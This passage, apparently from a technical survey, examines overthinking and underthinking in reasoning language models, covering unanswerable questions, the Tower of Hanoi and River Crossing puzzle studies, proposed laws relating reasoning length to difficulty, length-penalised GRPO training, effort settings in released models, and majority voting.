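When a fact was missing, the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, whereas the conventional models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 wrote slightly less. Most reasoning models were also less likely to decline to answer. However, o1 declined more often than any other model in the table, so training a model to reason does not necessarily make it worse at declining such questions.

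In R1's responses to the GSM8K questions, 95.5% expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average in about the second step. R1 then went back over the question, generated guesses about what the user meant and tried out assumptions. Doubting that a question is solvable is weaker than concluding that it isn't, so not all of these responses reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Even so, R1 declined to answer only about one question in six.

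Fan and colleagues suspect that the training of reasoning models does too little to limit the length of responses. Another cause may be that the training problems all have checkable answers, so a model is never rewarded for saying that a question has no answer. Other models can learn the habit from a few examples. After the researchers trained a small conventional model on 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas, it wrote longer answers to both complete and incomplete GSM8K questions and less often declined to answer.

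A model gets credit only if it identifies the gap and then declines to answer or asks for the missing fact. It gets none if it names the gap, states a reasonable assumption and answers on that basis, although many users would find that helpful. This strict scoring could explain some of the low rates, but it does not justify generating thousands of tokens about a variable with no assigned value. Later work on the problem includes *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

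## Puzzles made harder one step at a time

Questions with irrelevant details show how thinking can spoil an easy answer, but not how hard a question has to be before thinking helps. Researchers can look for that point with puzzles that grow in size while the rules stay the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four such puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). The paper became famous for reporting that the models fail completely on large puzzles. Its results on small puzzles received less attention but are more relevant to overthinking.

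### The four puzzles

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

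| Puzzle | Size n | Fewest moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 5 disks: 31 moves; 8 disks: 255 |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each: 24 moves |
| River Crossing | Actor–agent pairs | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs: 11 moves |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | |

The prompt states all the rules, so a larger puzzle needs more moves but no extra knowledge. A program plays out the model's list of moves and finds the first illegal one, if there is one. A solution counts as correct if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter solution exists.

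The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

### Three regimes

Shojaee and colleagues divide the results into three regimes. On small puzzles, the models without thinking were about as accurate as those with it, or more accurate, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models were more accurate. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero. With thinking on, Claude solved almost every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks but almost none with eight.

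The thinking models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was about to collapse. Then they used fewer, although they were mostly far below the token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

According to the paper's abstract, models without thinking outperform those with it on easy puzzles, but according to its results section, they are comparable or better. The second claim is safer because, with 25 attempts, a single failure changes accuracy by four points. A model that succeeds 25 times and one that succeeds 23 times could easily be equally good.

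One of the comparisons also favours the models without thinking, because it gives both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves a puzzle 80% of the time in 300 tokens without thinking, and 98% of the time in 3,000 tokens with it. Ten attempts without thinking use as many tokens as one with it, and at least one of the ten is almost certain to be right. But a user who gets a single answer is better off with thinking, unless a program can pick out the right attempt, which is possible for these puzzles but not for most questions.

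The same comparison on mathematics problems showed little difference on MATH500, a larger advantage for thinking on AIME 2024 and an even larger one on AIME 2025. This fits the first two regimes, but the models may also have seen more of the older problems in training. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, so the newer problems may not be harder.

### Where the right solution first appears

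Shojaee and colleagues also checked every complete list of moves in Claude's thinking. In Tower of Hanoi with up to four disks, a correct list usually appeared early, and later lists were correct less often. With five to seven disks, later lists were correct slightly more often than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct.

The decline on small puzzles partly results from how the researchers counted solutions. If a list of moves appeared more than once, they kept only its first appearance. Suppose a model writes the right solution, tries a wrong one, and then confirms the right one five times. The record contains one right solution followed by one wrong one, so accuracy seems to fall from 100% to zero, even though the model ended with the right answer.

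One complete example shows what this count leaves out. Claude immediately found the three-move solution to Tower of Hanoi with two disks, then repeated it six times. It wrote twice that the description of the goal seemed garbled or ambiguous, and before the last repetition it wrote "I'm overthinking this". Because the solution never changed, this overthinking was wasteful rather than harmful. The prompt's instruction to write out the full list of moves for every solution considered may have added to the length.

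### The dispute over large puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days. The comment, written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests.

One argument is that long solutions do not fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13. The revised Apple paper therefore omits puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models cut long lists short even though they could continue, and reports that several models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. That test had few trials, and a model that can state a method may still fail to carry it out. When Shojaee and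 colleagues put the method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves, well before the end of the list.

Claude's error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew, because a constant rate adding up over a longer list of moves does not fit the results. If Claude solved 95% of five-disk puzzles, which take at least 31 moves, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, which take at least 255 (0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66), but it solved almost none.

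Lawsen's clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original study tested such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. The revised paper drops those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also objects to using the number of moves to measure difficulty. Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but a simple rule gives each one, whereas a short Blocks World solution can take a lot of searching to find. The Apple results support this objection. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed River Crossing puzzles that needed about 10. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models saw fewer examples of River Crossing in training. They use puzzle size only to compare puzzles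 of the same kind.

In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen later described the comment as intended to be "obvious satire". The news site The Decoder reported that it was a joke filled with errors. Some readers had taken it for real research, including Shin (2025), whose journal club write-up, *The Illusion of Thinking*, later included a correction. The comment's point about unsolvable puzzles is still true, so the fact that it was a joke does not settle the argument.

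Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council ran a more careful test in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the same two disputed puzzles with ten trials for each set-up. In Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which is evidence against output length as the main cause. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

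River Crossing gave the opposite result. Once the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. It also used the most tokens on these puzzles, so its token use followed difficulty more closely than size.

### What remains of the easy regime

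Most of these objections do not apply to small puzzles. Tower of Hanoi with three disks can be solved in seven moves, or about 70 tokens, which is far below any output limit.

The exception is the objection about measuring difficulty, because a puzzle's size is an unreliable guide to how hard it is. The easy regime therefore has to mean puzzles that are easy for a given model, whatever their size. The Apple results on those puzzles agree with the comparison of Qwen3 models of different sizes, in which thinking added little for the larger models on the simplest tasks.

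The evidence that thinking lowers accuracy on easy puzzles is much weaker than the evidence that it wastes tokens. It relies on small samples, a comparison that allows several attempts, and a count that discards repeated right answers. The paper also presents its success rates as graphs, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had to estimate them by eye.

### Does thinking grow with difficulty?

Efficient thinking should follow difficulty in a regular way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, turn this idea into two proposed laws. They define a question's complexity, κ, as the smallest number of elementary steps in a correct solution. For an ideal model,

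thinking tokens ≈ a × κ

accuracy = e^(−λκ)

where a and λ are constants for that model. The second law follows if every step has the same chance of success and all of them have to succeed.

Nobody can calculate κ for an ordinary question, so the researchers test two consequences of the first law. Thinking should increase with complexity, and two unrelated questions asked together should take as much thinking in total as the two asked separately.

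To test the first consequence, the researchers wrote 40 questions in mathematics, science, language and programming, and made 30 versions of each. One question gives a small grid of numbers and a rule for updating it. Version 1 requires applying the rule once, and version 30 requires applying it 30 times. They sampled eight answers to each version and measured the rank correlation between the version number and the average amount of thinking.

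To test the second, they made 250 pairs of MATH500 problems from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry. Each model answered the two problems separately and then in a single prompt. The researchers measured

deviation = average of |C₁₂ − (C₁ + C₂)| / average of (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the thinking tokens for the separate problems and C₁₂ those for the pair. A deviation of zero means that thinking adds up perfectly. The latest version of the paper covers ten open models and one from Google:

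| Model | Correlation of thinking with complexity | Deviation from adding up |
|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.875 | 0.528 |
| Thinkless, 1.5 billion | 0.976 | 0.339 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 3.8 billion | 0.988 | 0.322 |
| R1-trained Qwen, 7 billion | 0.991 | 0.337 |
| AdaptThink, 7 billion | 0.995 | 0.327 |
| R1-trained Llama, 8 billion | 0.988 | 0.423 |
| R1-trained Qwen, 14 billion | 0.990 | 0.368 |
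| OpenReasoning-Nemotron, 14 billion | 0.993 | 0.354 |
| Sky-T1, 32 billion | 0.967 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion (3 active) | 0.992 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.976 | 0.343 |

All the models produced more reasoning for the more complex versions, but the smallest R1-trained model was the least consistent. Its correlation between complexity and amount of reasoning was only 0.15 on programming questions and was negative on language questions. Sometimes it wrote no reasoning.

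These high correlations do not rule out overthinking on easy questions. A rank correlation measures only order, so a model that used 1,000 tokens on version 1 and 1,030 on version 30 could still score 1. The proposed law also does not specify how large *a* should be, so a model that used 900 tokens on every elementary step would satisfy it exactly.

The models did worse on the second test, where the thinking for a pair of problems differed from the expected total by about a third to a half. Some of this is chance, since a model's answers to the same problem vary in length. If the typical variation is half the average length, eight answers per problem would produce a deviation of about 0.14 even in a model whose thinking adds up perfectly, which is well below the lowest result in the table. Even Thinkless and AdaptThink, which were trained to control the length of their thinking, were off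 by about a third.

For most pairs of problems, the model used fewer tokens than the total it used when given the two separately. The extra tokens may have been unnecessary, or the model may have stopped too early on the pair. The smallest R1-trained model used 2,177 tokens on a problem about choosing cookies and 3,547 on one about dividing polynomials, and it always got both right. Given both together, it used only 732 tokens and was right 25% of the time. This example of underthinking shows that a model can use too few tokens on problems it is able to solve.

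Zhang, Sun and colleagues then trained four small models to think about as long on a pair of problems as on the two problems separately. A larger model answered each problem and each pair eight times. From the correct answers, the researchers chose one for each problem and one for the pair, so that the lengths of the first two added up as closely as possible to the length of the third. They trained the small models to imitate these answers. A control group learned from randomly chosen correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

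| Model | Before training | Random correct answers | Answers chosen to add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained Qwen, 1.5 billion | 47.6% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| R1-trained Qwen, 7 billion | 61.5% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| R1-trained Llama, 8 billion | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 3.8 billion | 59.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% |

The control matters because imitating a stronger model helps by itself. Choosing answers whose lengths add up gained another 1.2 to 3.1 points. On the smallest model, the deviation fell from 0.528 to 0.314. That model's accuracy on the cookie and polynomial pair rose to 87.5%, but only after its thinking grew from 732 to 4,300 tokens, so the training fixed underthinking there. The accuracy gains do not show whether the training also shortens answers to easy questions.

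### Why accuracy can peak at a finite length

A simple theory explains why the best amount of reasoning depends on both the question and the model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, consider a long addition that a model can divide into steps. With few steps, each one combines many numbers and is easy to get wrong. With many steps, each one is simple, but there are more places to make a mistake. If T is the number of additions and N the number of steps, then

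accuracy = α × ((1 − E) × (1 − σ))ᴺ

where α is a constant. E is the chance of calculating a step incorrectly. It falls as steps get smaller and as the model's ability, M, rises, where M is the largest number of additions the model can handle in one step. σ is the chance of setting up the wrong step, for example by copying a number incorrectly, and it grows with the length of the whole problem.

As a small example, suppose α is 1, σ stays at 1%, and E = (T / (N × M))², so a step with twice as many additions is four times as likely to go wrong. The table compares a weaker model (M = 20) with a stronger one (M = 40).

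| Steps | 8 additions, weaker model | 8 additions, stronger model | 24 additions, weaker model | 24 additions, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 95.0% | 0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 90.3% | **96.1%** | 40.1% | 81.2% |
| 4 | **92.3%** | 95.1% | 65.9% | 87.7% |
| 6 | 91.7% | 93.5% | 73.7% | **88.6%** |
| 8 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 76.9% | 88.2% |
| 12 | – | – | **78.6%** | 86.0% |
| 24 | – | – | 74.0% | 77.4% |

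When errors are rare, the logarithm of accuracy is about −T² / (N × M²) − σN. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second gets larger. Their total is smallest when

best N ≈ T / (M × √σ)

In this example, a problem with three times as many additions needs three times as many steps, and a model with twice the ability needs half as many. Dividing the short problem into two steps raises the stronger model's score by only 1.1 points, and going from two steps to eight lowers it by 4.3 points.

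Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in small models that they trained only on addition. On problems with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with five steps, 89% with 12, and 68% with 24. When they trained it further with a reward for right answers, it moved towards using five steps by itself.

They also tested the conventional Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH, sampling 60 solutions of varying length for each question. The best length was 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and four for the one with 72 billion. For the smallest model, the best length tended to be longer on questions it more often got wrong, with a correlation of 0.57. For the largest model, accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at the best length than at the longest. That gap is probably inflated because they chose the best length after seeing the results, and some of the wrong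 solutions may be long because the model was confused.

Other research supports the general pattern. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best reasoning length for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose steadily from GSM8K through the five levels of MATH, and that more capable models settled on shorter reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaks at some reasoning length across ten tasks and a range of models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses different mathematics, modeling reasoning as a path through a tree of smaller decisions. It derives a threshold below which thinking makes answers worse, and a best reasoning depth for tasks above it.

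Wu and colleagues' theory fits plain step-by-step working better than it fits reasoning models. In their formula, one mistake ruins the answer and later steps never repair it, whereas reasoning models catch some of their mistakes. Extra steps in the formula also divide the work more finely, but when Claude repeated its three moves for two disks, or QwQ solved 2 + 3 thirteen times, the extra length came after the work was finished.

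## Training a model to choose how long to think

Wu and colleagues rewarded their addition models only for right answers. The models learned to avoid unnecessary steps because those steps led to more mistakes. On an easy question, the answer usually stays right even with extra thinking, so the same reward does little to shorten a model's thinking. Developers who want brief answers to easy questions have to reward brevity in some other way.

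### Why the usual reward tolerates long answers

A common method for training reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers each problem several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward, usually 1 or 0, with those of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of eight answers are right, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

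This reward does not depend on length, so QwQ's 901-token response to 2 + 3 would score no lower than one that stopped after 39 tokens. If all eight answers to a question are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with 97% accuracy gets all eight right 78% of the time. Easy questions therefore have little influence on training, and the length of a model's answers to them probably depends on what it learns from harder ones.

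GRPO can also favour long answers directly, because its original form divides each answer's effect by the number of tokens in it. A wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets a penalty of 1/5,000 per token, a tenth of the 1/500 per token for a wrong answer of 500 tokens. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet credit Liu and colleagues' *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) with identifying this bias, which can make wrong answers grow ever longer. Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation.

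Among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones, so the bias towards long answers should matter most on problems the model often gets wrong. Correcting this bias removes a push towards long answers but does not add one towards short answers.

### Charging for tokens

A simple remedy is to subtract a small charge, λ, for every token:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − λ × tokens

Suppose a model can answer an easy question with 96% accuracy in 200 tokens or 97% in 2,000. On a hard question, its accuracy is 20% with 200 tokens and 70% with 8,000. The table shows the average reward, with the better choice for each question in bold.

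| Charge per 1,000 tokens | Easy, brief | Easy, long | Hard, brief | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | **0.970** | 0.200 | **0.700** |
| 0.01 | **0.958** | 0.950 | 0.198 | **0.620** |
| 0.1 | **0.940** | 0.770 | **0.180** | −0.100 |

With no penalty for thinking, long thinking gets the higher reward on both questions. With a penalty of 0.01, the brief answer gets the higher reward on the easy question, but long thinking still does on the hard one. A penalty of 0.1 encourages underthinking, because the model gets a higher reward for giving up on a hard question that it could have solved 70% of the time.

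With a penalty of λ per token, longer thinking is worthwhile only if each additional right answer takes fewer than 1/λ tokens. That limit is 100,000 tokens at the middle penalty and 10,000 at the highest. In OptimalThinkingBench, Qwen3-235B used about 117,000 thinking tokens per additional right answer on easy questions and 29,000 extra output tokens on hard ones. A penalty between roughly 0.009 and 0.034 per 1,000 tokens would therefore favor longer thinking on the hard questions but not on the easy ones. Another model or set of questions would need a different penalty.

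When the length penalty also applies to wrong answers, training can push the model to give shorter wrong answers instead of correct ones. This happens if all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, because their rewards then differ only by length. Some methods avoid this by multiplying the reward by a number slightly below 1 for each token. With a factor of 0.9999, a right answer gets a reward of 0.996 after 39 tokens and 0.914 after 901, while a wrong one gets zero at any length.

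GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify a small length penalty. Suppose a model gives eight right answers, four with 39 tokens and four with 901. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, their rewards differ by less than 0.009. After the division, the short answers have an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, the same as right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. A penalty a hundred times smaller would give the same advantages. Kassenaar and colleagues warn that this diverts training from solving harder problems to trimming a few tokens, so they leave the division out.

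### Three modes in one small model

Kassenaar and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on R1's outputs and trained it to choose how much to think. The model starts each response by naming one of three modes. In the table, L is the number of tokens after the mode's name.

| Mode | Token cap in training | Reward for a right answer |
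|---|---|---|
| NoThink | 1,024 | 1.3 × 0.99984ᴸ |
| Short | 3,000 | 1.2 × 0.99994ᴸ |
| Long | None | 1 |

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a response that doesn't specify a mode gets −0.5. The reward for a right answer is highest in NoThink if the response uses up to about 800 tokens, in Short if it uses between about 800 and 3,000, and in Long if it uses more. Despite its name, NoThink allows some reasoning.

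These rewards allow some loss of accuracy. A correct 300-token answer in NoThink earns 1.24, so being right 81% of the time in NoThink gives as high an average reward as being right every time in Long.

The main difficulty was keeping all three modes in use. If one mode has a slight advantage, the model chooses it more often, training reinforces it more, and the others disappear. This happened within 30 to 50 training steps when the researchers tried two modes on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and more thinking did not fix the failed attempts, so the model gained nothing by choosing between modes. The chosen mode also did not control the length of the answer. Even when the model mostly chose Short, those answers averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as Long.

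For the three-mode version, the researchers switched to competition problems from MATH, which vary more in difficulty, and counted any answer that exceeded its mode's cap as wrong. During the first 45 of 90 training steps, they forced two of the eight answers to each problem into each mode and let the model choose the mode for the other two. They also adjusted the advantages to keep the modes balanced. If a mode made up only 10% of the model's choices, a right answer in that mode had 0.23 added to its advantage, the gap between 10% and an equal share of one third. A wrong answer in any overused mode except Long lost a similar amount.

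From step 60, right answers earned the same reward in every mode, and the balancing was gradually removed. At step 90, the model chose NoThink 20% of the time, Short 32% and Long 47%. This suggests the split does not depend on the special rewards, although only the last five steps ran without any balancing.

For comparison, they trained three other copies of the model, each to use only one mode. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per answer. The figures for each trained model are averages over three training runs.

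| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6%, 4,743 | 83.1%, 1,930 | 24.8%, 12,266 |
| NoThink only | 66.8%, 1,096 | 75.7%, 336 | 12.1%, 3,768 |
| Short only | 72.7%, 2,030 | 75.6%, 440 | 19.2%, 7,259 |
| Long only | 80.2%, 4,507 | 83.7%, 1,665 | 26.4%, 11,881 |
| Free choice | 78.2%, 2,810 | 78.1%, 459 | 24.9%, 10,716 |

The model with a free choice used 41% fewer tokens than the original on MATH500, 76% fewer on GSM8K and 13% fewer on AIME. Kassenaar and colleagues write that its accuracy stays within one or two points of the original's, but on GSM8K it fell by five points. The original model used about 29,000 more tokens for each additional correct answer on GSM8K, compared with about 138,000 on MATH500, so the largest percentage saving came where keeping accuracy took fewer tokens per answer. GSM8K is also not easy for this model, which got one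 problem in six wrong before the training.

The model's choice of mode depends partly on the question. When free to choose on MATH500, the model reached 78.2% accuracy with 2,810 tokens per question. Splitting the questions randomly between the Short-only and Long-only models would need about 3,850 tokens per question for the same accuracy. On GSM8K, the model used 459 tokens per question when free to choose, while a random mixture of NoThink-only and Long-only would need about 735 to match its accuracy. On AIME, where nearly every problem is hard for the model, choosing was hardly better than a random mixture.

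The choices also followed the five difficulty levels of MATH500, which the model never saw in training. The model used NoThink for most problems at the easiest level and few at the hardest. Long showed the opposite pattern, and Short was most common at the middle levels. The differences between levels grew as training went on.

As further evidence, the researchers note that from about step 50, answers in the two brief modes were right more often than answers in Long. Until step 45, the researchers assigned the mode for most answers and gave every mode the same problems. Once the model chose for itself, it used Long for the harder problems, and Long's accuracy fell below that of the brief modes. Long answers also look harmful in other studies because harder problems tend to get longer answers.

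The evidence about which modes the model chose on GSM8K is weaker, because the researchers did not record its choices. They infer from its short answers that it used NoThink almost every time, but its average of 459 tokens is closer to the Short-only model's 440 than to the NoThink-only model's 336.

Other methods have shortened responses as much, including Chen and colleagues' preference training, which did so for QwQ on MATH500 without using modes. According to Kassenaar and colleagues, AdaptThink and the similar AutoThink roughly halved response length on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept or improved its accuracy. The three-mode method is simpler than some alternatives because it doesn't need a separate training stage that teaches the modes with worked examples. However, its token caps must suit the task, and the researchers tested it on only one small model trained on mathematics.

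### What plain GRPO chooses

*Route-and-Generate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested which answer format a model chooses when its reward does not depend on length. It used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, that could already answer in four formats: a direct answer, short reasoning, code and long reasoning. The training questions ranged from common sense to competition mathematics.

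After plain GRPO training, the models chose long reasoning on nearly every test, including the easier ones. The pattern of rewards would explain this. Long reasoning earns more reward on harder problems because it is right more often. On easy ones, every format tends to produce the right answer, so the model gets no training signal to switch to a shorter format.

The researchers' own method, Rouge, ranks the right answers to each question by length. A right answer earns

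reward = ρ + (1 − ρ) / 2ᵏ

where k is the number of shorter right answers and ρ is a minimum reward between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.5, the shortest right answer earns 1, the next 0.75 and the one after that 0.625. A wrong answer earns 0. Even when every attempt at an easy question is right, the attempts now earn different rewards.

During training, a small separate router decides how many attempts at each question to make in each format. Formats whose answers earn more get a larger share of the attempts:

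new share ∝ reference share × e^(average reward / β)

If the reference shares are equal and β is 0.25, a format with an average reward of 0.9 gets 3.3 times as many attempts as one with 0.6. The researchers start with a large β, which keeps the shares nearly equal, and lower it as training continues. After training, they discard the router, and the model names a format at the start of each answer.

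The results for the 7-billion-parameter model include:

| Test | Plain GRPO: accuracy, tokens | Rouge: accuracy, tokens | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3%, 276 | 84.4%, 10 | 96% |
| GSM8K | 92.3%, 445 | 92.4%, 347 | 22% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 66.4%, 639 | 64.0%, 407 | 36% |
| MATH | 77.9%, 1,232 | 77.4%, 1,106 | 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7%, 3,159 | 20.0%, 3,024 | 4% |

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model trained with plain GRPO used 266 more tokens per question but was no more accurate. The right training can almost eliminate this overthinking. The savings were smaller on harder mathematics, as Kassenaar and colleagues also found.

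However, Rouge lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model also lost 3.3 points on SVAMP, a set of elementary math word problems. The gain on AIME 2024 amounts to one more problem solved.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested O1-Pruner, a method that rewards shorter answers without choosing a format. It reduced the larger model's accuracy on MATH to 52.8%, with 693 tokens per answer, and they attribute such losses to underthinking. But on GSM8K, O1-Pruner scored 79.4% with 306 tokens, while Rouge scored 92.4% with 41 more. On CommonsenseQA, O1-Pruner scored 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. Its training must have harmed the model in ways other than shortening its answers, so these results are poor evidence about length penalties in general.

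### How released models learn effort levels

Raschka reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, come in three sizes with about five or six effort settings each. Developers have published less about how they train such settings.

One direct approach is to vary the penalty per token during training. The American company Thinking Machines did this with Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. It varied the effort level given in the system message, the instructions at the start of a prompt, and adjusted the penalty to match.

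The effort level thus indicates to the model how heavily tokens are penalized. In the example above, the best response to the hard question takes 8,000 tokens at a penalty of 0.01 and 200 at a penalty of 0.1. A low effort setting therefore saves tokens but causes some underthinking on hard questions. The best response to the easy question is brief at both penalties, so a well-trained model should answer it briefly even without a low effort setting.

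Inkling's effort can be any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a guide for developers, lists 0.3 as low, 0.6 as medium and 0.9, the default, as high. It warns that a higher value does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response on every question.

Inkling's reasoning also became terser during training, although the reward did not target its style. It dropped grammatical words but remained understandable. Penalizing tokens can therefore shorten the wording of reasoning as well as reduce the number of steps, so a lower token count alone does not show that a model has stopped repeating itself.

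*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes: one without thinking, "Think High" and "Think Max". DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the different modes, each with its own length penalty and limit on the amount of text. It then combined more than ten specialists, including experts in subjects such as mathematics and programming, into a single model. In this last stage, the combined model writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards the relevant specialist's.

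For Think Max, DeepSeek also adds an instruction to the prompt that requires maximum effort "with no shortcuts permitted" and has the model write out every intermediate step, alternative and rejected hypothesis. This may help at the limit of the model's ability, but it encourages overthinking on easy questions. The later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaces named levels with a number from 1 to 100 in the system message, according to the prompt format reproduced in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026).

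OpenAI's gpt-oss models also have a fixed set of effort modes. He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) write that open-source developers had largely failed to reproduce this kind of control. They developed ThinkDial, an openly published recipe for training a model to switch between such modes.

*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Its reasoning effort can be set to low, high or max, and the default is max, according to Kimi's developer guide, *Use reasoning effort*. An application that doesn't change the setting therefore requests the most thinking for every question, including easy ones.

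## A small model with many attempts against a large model with one

Besides training a model to stop reasoning sooner, a service can choose between asking a small model the same question several times and asking a large model once. The better choice depends on how often the small model is right and whether the service has a way to pick out its right answers.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p on each attempt. A majority vote over three attempts is right if at least two of them are, so

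accuracy with three votes = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 90%, accuracy rises to 97.2% with three votes and 99.1% with five. If p is 40%, accuracy falls to 35.2% with three votes and 31.7% with five, because the wrong answer is more common and extra votes make it more likely to win. The last two columns of the table mix the two kinds of question.

| Votes | Right 90% of the time | Right 40% of the time | Half of each | 80% easier, 20% harder |
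|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | **66.2%** | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% | **85.7%** |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 64.4% | 85.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

On the easier question, extra votes soon add little accuracy. Going from one vote to three takes 28 extra attempts for each additional right answer, from three to five takes 103, and from five to seven takes 343. Extra votes on such a question only waste compute, whereas a longer chain of reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

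Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found the rise and fall of the mixed columns in real data. They asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from four test sets, and found that accuracy often rose with the first few votes and then declined. In the two-answer case, let α be the share of questions that the model gets right with probability p₁, above one half, and let p₂, below one half, be the probability for the rest. Accuracy rises and then falls if p₁ + p₂ > 1 and

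α / (1 − α) > [p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂)] / [p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1)]

The paper's theorem has the condition on α the wrong way round, but its experiments agree with this version. The best number of votes is then about

2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

This gives 2.8 for the evenly split set and 5.7 for the mostly easy one, in line with the peaks at three and five votes in the table.

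When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote over many attempts picks the right one if it is more common than any single wrong one. Among 500 claims to fact-check, GPT-3.5 labeled one claim correctly 67% of the time, so a large vote gets it right. For another claim, it chose the right label 34% of the time and one wrong label 56% of the time, so a large vote gets it wrong. In competition mathematics, wrong answers tend to scatter over many numbers, so a vote can find the right answer even when the model reaches it in well under half of its attempts.

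### Searching with a verifier

A vote uses only the final answers. In August 2024, Snell and colleagues tested what a small model could gain from a trained verifier, and whether the best method depends on the question's difficulty. They used Google's PaLM 2-S*, which is now old, but later studies still build on the experiment.

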